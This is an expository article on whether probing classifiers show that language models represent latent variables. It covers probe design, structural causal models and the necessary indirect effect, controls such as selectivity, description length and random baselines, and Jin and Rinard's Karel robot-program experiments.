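# Does probing accuracy show that a language model represents the latent causes of its text?

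## Probing classifiers and structural causal models

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from the internal states of a larger model, usually a language model. Researchers have used probes to look for properties such as parts of speech, verb tense, sentence length and the state of a board game. They broadly agree on how to run a probe, but much less on what a high score means.

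Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text contained the actions and the grid before and after each program, but not the robot's position along the way. If a probe can recover those intermediate positions from the language model's internal states, the model may have learned to represent them. However, part of the probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned, because its training examples are labeled with the correct positions.

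### Next-token prediction and hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. In its basic training, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. After "He is the", a good model gives "king" some probability and "of" very little. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, without using labels for grammar, topic or anything else.

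Between input and prediction lies a stack of layers. At every layer, and for every token position, the model computes a vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. This vector is the hidden state. Only the last layer's hidden state feeds directly into the prediction, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y))

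Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, emb(x) is the final hidden state and unemb(y) is a vector that the model stores for that candidate. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives each candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. So the hidden state after "He is the" has to contain the information needed to favour "king". Its entries are unlabelled, though, so researchers use probes to find out what information they contain.

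### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for the robot's position, researchers hold the language model's parameters fixed, run programs through it, and store the hidden states it computes after each action. They run the same programs in a simulator and label each stored state with the robot's true position at that point. They then train the probe on some of these labelled examples and test it on the rest. The share of test examples it gets right is its raw accuracy, before any baseline is subtracted. Jin and Rinard built labelled datasets of 500,000 samples for this and averaged the hidden states across layers to get one vector per action.

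*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the original model as f, which maps a text x to an output. The model computes f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a guess about a property z. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its labelled data as well as on the original model and its training data. Without further information, an accuracy of 88% could be due in large part to any of the four.

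The method is about a decade old. Belinkov traces it to work from 2015 on word vectors. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained classifiers on the hidden states of a neural translation system to find out how much grammar it had learned without any being built in. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector representing the whole sentence. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image classifiers by Alain and Bengio (2016). They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without influencing it. The comparison is good up to a point, but a probe, unlike a thermometer,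 must first be trained on examples labelled with the correct answers.

Alain and Bengio's probes were linear, meaning that they had the form

probe(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state and training chooses the numbers in W and b. To locate a robot on an eight-by-eight grid, W would have 64 rows, one per cell. The probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each cell, adds an offset, and picks the cell with the highest total. Nothing more elaborate can happen inside it. Training it is also a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. With large language models the usual layout, as *LPASS* (2025) describes it, is one linear probe after each layer, predicting something simple such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

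The alternative to a linear probe is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has intermediate layers and can combine entries in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Jin and Rinard tried a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, and a larger MLP with layers of 256 and 1,024 units.

A case that Lee and colleagues recount shows how much this choice matters. Researchers probed a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The first result alone would have suggested that the model does not encode the board linearly. A stone's colour follows from whose it is and whose turn it is, but combining those two facts requires an exclusive-or, which an MLP can compute and a linear probe can't. If an MLP had scored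 well on black and white, it would have been fair to wonder whether the language model or the probe had computed the exclusive-or.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. The error fell because deeper layers put the information about the image in a more usable form. They cannot add to that information, because each layer computes its output from the layer before, and the data processing inequality guarantees that such a chain never gains information about its starting point. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the same picture, which contains the same information in a form that a person cannot quickly recognize. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a property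 may be present long before it is accessible. The robot's position is an extreme case, because the starting grid and the list of actions already determine it.

### Structural causal models

A probe's accuracy could come from the language model or from the probe itself. Jin and Rinard address this causal question with a structural causal model (SCM), a directed graph of variables with a rule for how each variable's causes produce it.

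Their introductory example is about employees taking umbrellas to work. It has four variables: the weather, the forecast, the late start (whether the employee is running late) and the umbrella (whether the employee takes one). Arrows run from the weather to the forecast, and from the weather, the forecast and the late start to the umbrella. No arrow points to the weather or the late start, so these are exogenous variables, meaning that their causes are not part of the SCM.

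In an SCM, a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, which means only that one variable may influence another. Jin and Rinard draw no arrow from the weather to the late start, so they assume that rain never makes anyone late. That may be unrealistic for people who commute by car, but it's fine for an illustration. They also assume that the graph has no loops, so no variable can be a cause of itself.

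The forecast is a mediator because part of the weather's effect on umbrellas passes through it. No path from the weather leads through the late start, so it isn't a mediator, but it can be a moderator, a variable that changes the strength (sometimes the direction) of an effect without transmitting it. For example, the forecast has no effect on someone who is late and rushes out without checking it.

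To study a mediator, you need to intervene on it, at least on paper. The notation do(Forecast = sun) stands for forcing the weather station to announce sun whatever the weather. This removes the arrow from the weather to the forecast and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Forcing a sunny forecast is different from observing one. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the station forecasts rain on 90% of rainy days and never on sunny ones. Only about 4% of days with a sunny forecast are rainy (0.03 out of 0.73), because the forecast is evidence about the weather. If you force the station to announce sun every day, it still rains on 30% of days.

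### The necessary indirect effect

How much of the weather's effect on umbrellas is due to the forecast? Jin and Rinard answer with the necessary indirect effect (NIE), the part of an effect that disappears when you cut one causal path:

NIE = E[Umbrella | Weather = rain] − E[Umbrella | Weather = rain, do(Forecast = sun)]

E stands for the expected value, which for a yes-or-no matter like carrying an umbrella is just its probability. The first term is the chance of an umbrella on an ordinary rainy day. The second is the chance on a rainy day when the station has had to announce sun. To put numbers in, keep the invented station from above and add these chances, which are invented too:

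| Weather | Forecast | Chance of an umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | 0.80 |
| Rain | Sun | 0.30 |
| Sun | Rain | 0.50 |
| Sun | Sun | 0.10 |

On a rainy day the forecast is rain nine times out of ten, so the first term is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. If we force the forecast to sun, the chance drops to 0.30, so the NIE is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. The total effect of rain rather than sun is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The remaining 0.20 is the effect of people looking out of the window when they get no warning.

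To add a moderator to this example, suppose the employee starts late on one morning in six and ignores the forecast on those mornings. The NIE of 0.45 is then a weighted average of 0.54 on punctual mornings and zero on late ones. The late start reduces the measured effect without transmitting any of it.

The quantity is defined by subtraction because holding a variable fixed can isolate the direct effect of the weather, but not its indirect effect through the forecast. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains that holding the forecast fixed blocks the indirect path, but the direct arrow from weather to umbrella has no variable in the middle to hold fixed. Pearl's natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping the weather sunny and letting the forecast behave as it would on a rainy day. In the invented example, that gives 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.36.

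People also abbreviate Pearl's quantity to NIE. Both figures are correct, and they differ because a forecast of rain makes more difference when it is really raining (0.50 against 0.40). Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, the source of Jin and Rinard's version, calls Pearl's quantity the sufficient indirect effect. It measures the effect that the path through the forecast would have alone, while the necessary effect measures how much would be lost without that path. From here on, NIE means the necessary effect.

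Weinberger's definition is also slightly more general than the umbrella formula. He sets the mediator to whatever value it would have had under the comparison condition, here sunny weather. This is the same as do(Forecast = sun) only because the invented station never forecasts rain on a sunny day. For a less reliable station, you would have to use the mix of forecasts it usually gives on sunny days.

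### Decoded, learned, used

Belinkov found that early probing papers described a good score as a sign of a representation's "quality" or "readability", or of the "extractability" of some information, often without defining the term. Some also took the score to show how the model performs its task. It helps to distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the variable, that the language model learned to represent it, and that the language model uses it.

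Raw accuracy is direct evidence for the weaker claim, that a property can be decoded. Lee and colleagues define this claim for linear probes: a property is linearly represented if some weights W and bias b give an average error below a chosen tolerance. They require each such claim to name the model, the place in the model, the property and the data, and the Othello stones are a good reason to do so. The stones also show why a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that this probe, with these labels, cannot recover.

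A variable can pass that test even if nothing has learned it. Adi and colleagues represented each sentence as the average of its word vectors and trained a classifier to predict which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. The classifier scored between 45% and 65%, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered its accuracy, so it was not relying on words typical of long sentences. Adi and colleagues attributed most of the result to the arithmetic of averaging. If the numbers in word vectors scatter roughly around zero, they cancel more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences tend to have shorter vectors.

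Saying that a language model *learned* the robot's position means that its training is responsible for what the probe detects. The SCM helps express this as a causal claim about the training text. It treats the in-between positions as latent variables, which help to produce the text but never appear in it. Jin and Rinard test the claim with an NIE in which the trained language model replaces the forecast as the mediator.

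A model might learn to represent a variable but not use it to make predictions. Belinkov points out that training a probe on a frozen model's stored hidden states leaves the model's original task out of the experiment. The probe does not predict the next token, and its score would be the same if the later layers did not use the robot's position. Testing whether they use it requires editing the hidden state to encode a different position, running the rest of the model, and checking whether its predictions change to match.

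## How a probe can score well when the model has not learned the variable

A probe can recover the robot's position from a language model that never learned to track it. The probe might compute the position itself or memorize its labels. The hidden states might be so varied that a probe can extract almost anything from them, even before the language model is trained. Or the probe might detect something simpler that coincides with the labels. Researchers have a control for each possibility, but none of the controls fully rules out the possibility it tests.

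### When the probe computes the variable

Imagine a robot that starts at zero on a line and takes ten steps, each to the left or to the right. Suppose a language model only stores the list of steps: the i-th entry of its hidden state, xᵢ, is +1 if step i went right and −1 if it went left. The model never adds the steps up. Even so, a linear probe can recover the position exactly, because

position = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀

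and this is a weighted sum in which every weight is one.

A probe of the form softmax(Wh + b), which chooses among the possible positions, works just as well. Each candidate position p has all ten weights equal to p and an offset of −p²/2. If the steps add up to s, the candidate's score is ps − p²/2, which is highest when p = s. For example, after seven steps right and three left, s is 4, so position 4 scores 8, while positions 2 and 6 score 6 each. The probe would do all the addition itself and be right every time, including on lists that were not in its training data.

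Jin and Rinard's language model might likewise contain only a syntactic record of the prompt and the actions, from which the probe computes the robot's positions.

If the robot turns 90 degrees left or right each time instead of stepping, its facing direction is the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, modulo 4. A linear probe already fails with two turns. Two turns the same way leave the robot facing backwards, and two opposite turns leave it facing forwards. The probe's score for "backwards" minus its score for "forwards" has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c. This difference must be positive for right-right and for left-left. Adding those two cases cancels the weights and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. The difference must also be negative for right-left and for left-right. Adding those two gives 2c again, so c would have to be negative as well, which is impossible. The same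 exclusive-or made the colours of Othello stones hard for linear probes.

The popular remedy of using only linear probes therefore works for some variables and not for others. On this transcript, if the model had computed neither variable, a linear probe would fail on the facing direction but still succeed on the position. If a model did track the facing direction, it might arrange the four directions around a circle, where a linear probe could easily tell them apart. Lee and colleagues list studies that found such circular arrangements for days of the week and months of the year. A linear probe's success on facing direction would therefore be better evidence that the model had learned the variable than its success on position. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a transcript that also included the product x₁x₂ would make the two-turn case linear.

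Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting probes at all. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, its uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the hidden state. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly for a real language model. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also starts from this difficulty. But a probe's average loss on new examples (its cross-entropy) can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the property. A more accurate probe usually gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel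 and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe you can train, however complex. They call the question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task "a false dichotomy".

The data-processing inequality, by which processing never adds information, then leads them to an awkward result. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, computes its hidden states from a sentence S, so those states can't contain more about the sentence's grammar than S does. Now assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. This is a mild assumption, since the states are long vectors of real numbers and exact coincidences hardly ever happen. It means that somebody could in principle work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence. Working backwards is also a kind of processing, so the sentence can't contain more than the hidden states either:

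I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

A hidden state that preserves the starting grid and the list of actions contains all the information there is about the robot's position, whether or not the language model has learned anything about positions. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing should measure how easy the information is to extract rather than how much there is. They didn't define ease, but pointed out that it can't be just the number of layers in the probe, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is large enough.

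They did propose a baseline, called a control function, which removes context by replacing each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word at that position. The gain is the information in the full hidden state minus the information in the fixed vector. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's hidden states reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39, so the gain was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Tamil the estimated gain was −3.5%, although a true gain can never be negative. The estimate can be negative because the probes had limited training data and missed different amounts of the information available to them.

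Better probes would remove the negative numbers, but the gain would still measure a property of the language, such as English or Tamil, rather than of the model. With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that a sentence gives about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself gives. It would therefore be the same for any language model whose hidden states preserve the sentence.

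### When the probe memorizes its labels

A flexible probe trained on many examples can also score well by memorizing each word's label instead of learning a rule. If "dog" is nearly always a noun, the probe can identify the word from the hidden state and output the label it had in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorize.

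They started from an ordinary task, which was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. Then they built a control task with the same sentences and the same 45 tags. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real data, and attached it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might count as an adverb throughout. The label for "dog" tells you nothing about the label for "cat", so a probe can only succeed by memorizing the words one by one. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

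selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it was nearly as good at random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled its selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most common way to constrain probes, did not help. Even the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, which is a lot of memorization for such a simple probe. Hewitt and Liang suggested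 comparing a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, instead of to a thermometer, as Alain and Bengio had.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe on that layer can rely more on memorization. If they are right, the second layer may represent parts of speech better despite its lower accuracy.

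Pimentel and colleagues objected to penalizing memorization, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They also pointed out that the control task is artificially easy. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with a default guess for unfamiliar words.

The language model, and not just the probe, may also be able to learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method in which the language model itself produces the labels in response to a prompt. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the methods compared, although other evidence in the same paper suggested otherwise. The control task depends on the representation contributing nothing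 to success on random labels, and with this method the language model may well contribute.

For the robot, a more basic problem is that selectivity doesn't detect computation by the probe. Ten steps left or right give 1,024 possible lists and eleven possible final positions. Suppose a control task assigns each list one of those positions at random. A linear probe has only 121 adjustable numbers, so it can't store 1,024 unrelated labels, and it could only guess on lists outside its training data. It would still score 100% on the true positions by adding up the steps. Its selectivity would be excellent even though the hidden states contained only a transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if memorization is the only worry,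 but too strong if the probe can do arithmetic.

Voita and Titov took another approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Accuracy at the end of training hides how many examples the probe needed to get there, and memorizing takes more examples than learning a simple rule. Their method puts a price on those examples. Imagine that you and a colleague both have the hidden states, but only you have the labels, and you want to send them in as few bits as possible. You divide the examples into blocks and send the first block without any help from a probe. You both then train the same probe on what you have sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent, and continue. The total length of this online code is

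L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | hidden states of block i + 1)

K is the number of labels, and tᵢ is the number of examples sent by the end of block i. The probe θᵢ has trained on those tᵢ examples, and p_θᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct labels of the next block. The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, where S is the number of blocks. A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the total if it is correct and a lot if it is wrong.

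Suppose there are four possible labels and 800 examples, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes two bits per label, or 200 bits. If the retrained probes reduce this to 1 bit per label in the second block, 0.5 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth, each of those blocks takes 100 bits, and the total is 500. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. A probe that had to memorize random labels would stay near two bits per label for much longer.

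Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP at its default settings, which had shown low selectivity. At ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code for the real tags was 96 kilobits long and the code for the random tags was 515. At layer 0, which consists of ELMo's word vectors before it takes context into account, the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make its selectivity negative. The code for the real tags was still much shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302.

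Description length comes close to the measure of ease that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. In the toy case, however, a probe can easily learn to add up the steps, because ten suitably different lists are enough to fix its ten weights. The positions would therefore have a short code even though the language model had never computed them. Description length can show that a probe needed little training to produce the labels, but not how much of the computation was already in the hidden states.

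### When untrained features are enough

You can also test what the language model contributes by training a probe on the hidden states of a model with the same architecture but random weights. If this probe does almost as well as the one trained on the original model, the language model's training can't be responsible for most of the original probe's score.

Zhang and Bowman ran this baseline in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), using untrained recurrent networks with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. By Hewitt and Liang's account, the untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones at part-of-speech tagging. The trained networks did clearly better when the probes had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also found that neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained networks, so easier memorization probably doesn't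 explain the trained networks' advantage.

Hewitt and Liang saw the same pattern when they ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. An untrained network mixes its inputs without destroying the information in them, and a word alone usually determines its part of speech. The gap was larger when the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically, with 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained network.

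The second layer beat a random network by only 0.3 points in part-of-speech accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4 and the random network's was 20.6, so the two probes probably reached similar scores by different means. Comparing accuracy with a random baseline can therefore make a trained model seem to have learned less than it has. It can also make a model seem to have learned more. If training teaches a language model to preserve its input, while a random network scrambles it, the trained model will score higher even though the probe is still adding up the steps.

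#### Why random features work

There is a mathematical reason why untrained networks do so well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, adapted a classical result about random features to probing. Take k latent variables and a vector of d random features of the input, each no larger than K in absolute value. Suppose that each latent variable is an average over all possible random features, with suitable weights, and let R be a limit on the size of those weights (on their root mean square, to be exact). Then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear probe whose mean squared error is at most ε, provided that

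d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

The proof treats the network's d random features as a sample from all possible features. An average over the sample approaches the average over all features as d grows, and the expected squared error is at most kK²R²/d. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε, which gives the stated probability.

With enough random features, a linear probe can recover any variable that meets the condition, even if no part of the network has learned anything about it. The number of features needed depends on R, which is small for a smooth variable. A variable that flips back and forth as the input changes, as the facing direction does with every turn, can have a very large R and may require far more features than any real network has. The proposition shows that a probe can succeed this way in wide networks, but experiments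 are needed to show whether this happens at practical sizes.

#### Predicting the hidden state from the variable

Kutluozen and colleagues propose to run the regression backwards as well. An ordinary linear probe predicts the latent variables from the features, and its forward R² is the share of the latent variables' variance that it explains. The reverse R² is the share of the features' variance that a linear function of the latent variables explains:

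R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

Here f is the feature vector, z is the vector of latent variables, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and offset. Suppose f has 100 entries of equal variance, where two are the latent variables and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A forward probe gives those 98 zero weight and scores 1, while the reverse R² is 0.02.

They tested this in a simulation with two latent variables, drawn at random from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned each pair into an input, and a small neural network turned the input into features. They left some networks untrained and trained others to report the latent variables, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. These are the results for networks with 1,024 features:

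| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

The forward probe doesn't separate the three, since its score was already close to perfect for the untrained networks at a width of about 100. Reverse R² separates them clearly. Weight decay plausibly has its effect because it penalizes large weights. The network needs large output weights to read off latent variables that account for little of the features' variance, so the penalty pushes the latent variables into the directions in which the features vary most.

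That explanation also shows the limits of reverse R², which measures how much of the representation a set of variables accounts for, not whether the network learned them. Both trained networks had learned to report the latent variables perfectly, yet one of them scored only 0.7841. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low score only rules out a representation in which the variables dominate linearly. A network can encode a variable faithfully along a curve, or in a direction with little variance, and still score low. A robot's facing direction would have this problem if the model arranged the directions in a circle and the researcher numbered them from 0 to 3.

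Their tests on real models covered only vision encoders, not language models. In one test, they showed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, drawings of four people and two animals in known places. Forward probes recovered the places with an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Tuning the regression penalty raised the random network's R² to 0.66. So at a realistic width of 768 features, random features helped but were not sufficient. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one.

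The two measures disagreed elsewhere. On two standard sets of test images, dSprites and MPI3D, the trained encoders had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R² than the random ones. Larger versions of DINOv3 differed from smaller ones in the same way. A larger model presumably represents more things, so each takes up a smaller share of its representation. The robot's position would probably also take up a small share in a language model that has to keep track of a program's syntax, obstacles and much else. A low reverse R² would therefore be little evidence about whether that model had learned the position, though a high one would be impressive.

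Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared probe accuracy with manifold capacity, a geometric measure that doesn't involve training a probe. They had models evaluate nested Boolean expressions one operation at a time and write down each result. At every stage, they measured how well the hidden states separated cases where a given operation came out true from cases where it came out false. Manifold capacity is high when the two groups stay separable in a small number of random dimensions. It rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell soon afterwards, and rose again when a later operation used that result. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the model had computed the value. By then the model had also written the result, so the probe could have been partly detecting a record of that text.

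### When the labels coincide with something else

The discussion so far assumes that the probe's labels measure the intended variable. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. The researchers tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, has separate representations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning means looking for the best explanation of some observations). Following common practice, they took 250 tasks of each kind from three benchmarks: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0, science questions from ARC-Challenge, and αNLI tasks, where the model chooses the better explanation of two observations.

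At layer 32 of 40, linear probes identified whether a task was deductive, inductive or abductive with 100% accuracy on tasks outside their training data. But each type of task came from a different benchmark, so a probe that detected only the benchmark's vocabulary or layout would also have scored 100%. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the comparison was limited to LogiQA and ARC, which both offer four answer options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

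To remove the influence of format, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the task's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the original separation was entirely due to format.

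The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Source and reasoning mode coincide perfectly in Sahoo and colleagues' data, so subtracting everything that source predicts linearly also subtracts everything that reasoning mode predicts linearly. The regression essentially moves the average hidden state of each benchmark to the same point. A linear probe can't learn to separate groups with identical averages, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfect representation of deduction. Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, saying that the procedure may also remove genuine signal. The safe conclusion is that 100% accuracy on these labels is evidence neither for nor against a representation of reasoning mode, because the labels can't distinguish mode from source.

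The paper offers two further arguments. The first is based on shifting the hidden states from one mode's average towards another's, which raised accuracy on previously failed tasks to 40.0%, compared with 31.7% for shifts in random directions. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The second is based on matching the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three modes. The match agreed with the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, and the paper treats this as little better than the 33.3% expected by chance. But if the comparison covers most of the 750 tasks, the nine-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and the benchmarks' different subject matter could have produced it.

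A better control holds the unwanted variable fixed instead of subtracting it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which states will let the model recover the answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The control probes are trained on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position, so they can use only position to predict success. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 main probes.

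This works because success still varies among states at the same position. Reasoning mode doesn't vary within the benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues used, so reshuffling their data could not help. They would need new tasks that differ in reasoning mode but match in format. For other properties of ordinary text, researchers can sometimes write naturalistic counterfactuals, which are realistic variants that change one property and keep the rest much the same.

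In a grid world, every program has the same format and a simulator supplies the labels, so differences between benchmarks are not a concern. But the starting grid and the actions so far determine the robot's position under the grid world's rules, so nobody can vary the position while holding them fixed. Jin and Rinard's mediation analysis changes the rules instead, and tests whether probes can recover positions under rules that the language model never trained on.

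## The Karel grid world and the first probing results

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on robot programs and probed it for the states each program passes through. Their central idea was to then train new probes on the states the same programs would have produced under different rules.

Jin and Rinard chose programs because, unlike an English sentence, a program has an exact meaning. Anyone can work out what it does to a given input. They identify a program's meaning with its trace, the sequence of states it goes through as it runs. They first posted the work in 2023 and presented a revised version, with longer programs and more probes, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

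### Robots, grids and programs

Karel is a programming language that Stanford developed in the 1970s to teach beginners. A Karel program steers a robot around an eight-by-eight grid in which some cells contain obstacles or markers. Jin and Rinard removed the language's loops and conditionals, which left straight-line programs, or plain lists of actions. The five actions are "move", which takes the robot one cell forward unless an obstacle is in the way; "turnLeft" and "turnRight", which turn it 90 degrees; and "putMarker" and "pickMarker", which add a marker to its cell or remove one.

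Suppose the robot starts in column 3 of row 5, counting rows from the top. It faces right, and there is an obstacle in column 5 of the same row. A program of six actions then has this trace:

| Step | Action | Column, row | Facing | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 3, 5 | right | no |
| 1 | move | 4, 5 | right | yes |
| 2 | move | 4, 5 | right | yes |
| 3 | putMarker | 4, 5 | right | yes |
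| 4 | turnLeft | 4, 5 | up | no |
| 5 | move | 4, 4 | up | no |
| 6 | turnRight | 4, 4 | right | no |

The obstacle blocks the second move, so the robot stays where it is. The training text for this program would show the grid at step 0, the grid at step 6 (with a marker left behind in row 5) and the six actions. It would not show the states at steps 1 to 5 or explain what any action does. "turnLeft" is an arbitrary token to an untrained model, and a model could connect it with a change of direction only by comparing many grids and programs.

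To make each training example, Jin and Rinard drew a random program of six to ten actions, ran it on five random grids, and wrote out the five before-and-after pairs followed by the program. They used five pairs because many different programs could fit a single pair. Each grid is 64 tokens, one per cell, so the model reads 640 tokens of grids before the first action. The same program has a different trace on each grid. For example, without the obstacle, the second move would have taken the robot to column 5. The revised version used 500,000 programs.

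The before-and-after pairs work like the tests programmers write to check their code. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued in 2020 that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, allowed an exception for programs paired with tests. They added that the developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret the tests, which Jin and Rinard did not do.

### Three phases of training

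The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with 350 million parameters. Jin and Rinard took the architecture from CodeGen, a family of models for writing code, but started with random parameters, so the model had no prior knowledge. They trained it only to predict the next token, using 2.5 billion tokens, or about six passes through the corpus. This takes around eight days on a single graphics processor.

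In each test, the model received five pairs of starting and final grids from a new program and wrote its own program by greedy decoding, always choosing the token to which it assigned the highest probability. Its program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids, even if it differed from the program used to make the test.

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the model's progress to a child learning to speak. In the first phase, babbling, the model produced repetitive strings of actions. It then acquired syntax and wrote programs that looked like real solutions but didn't work. In the last phase it acquired meaning, and the share of correct programs rose to 92.4%.

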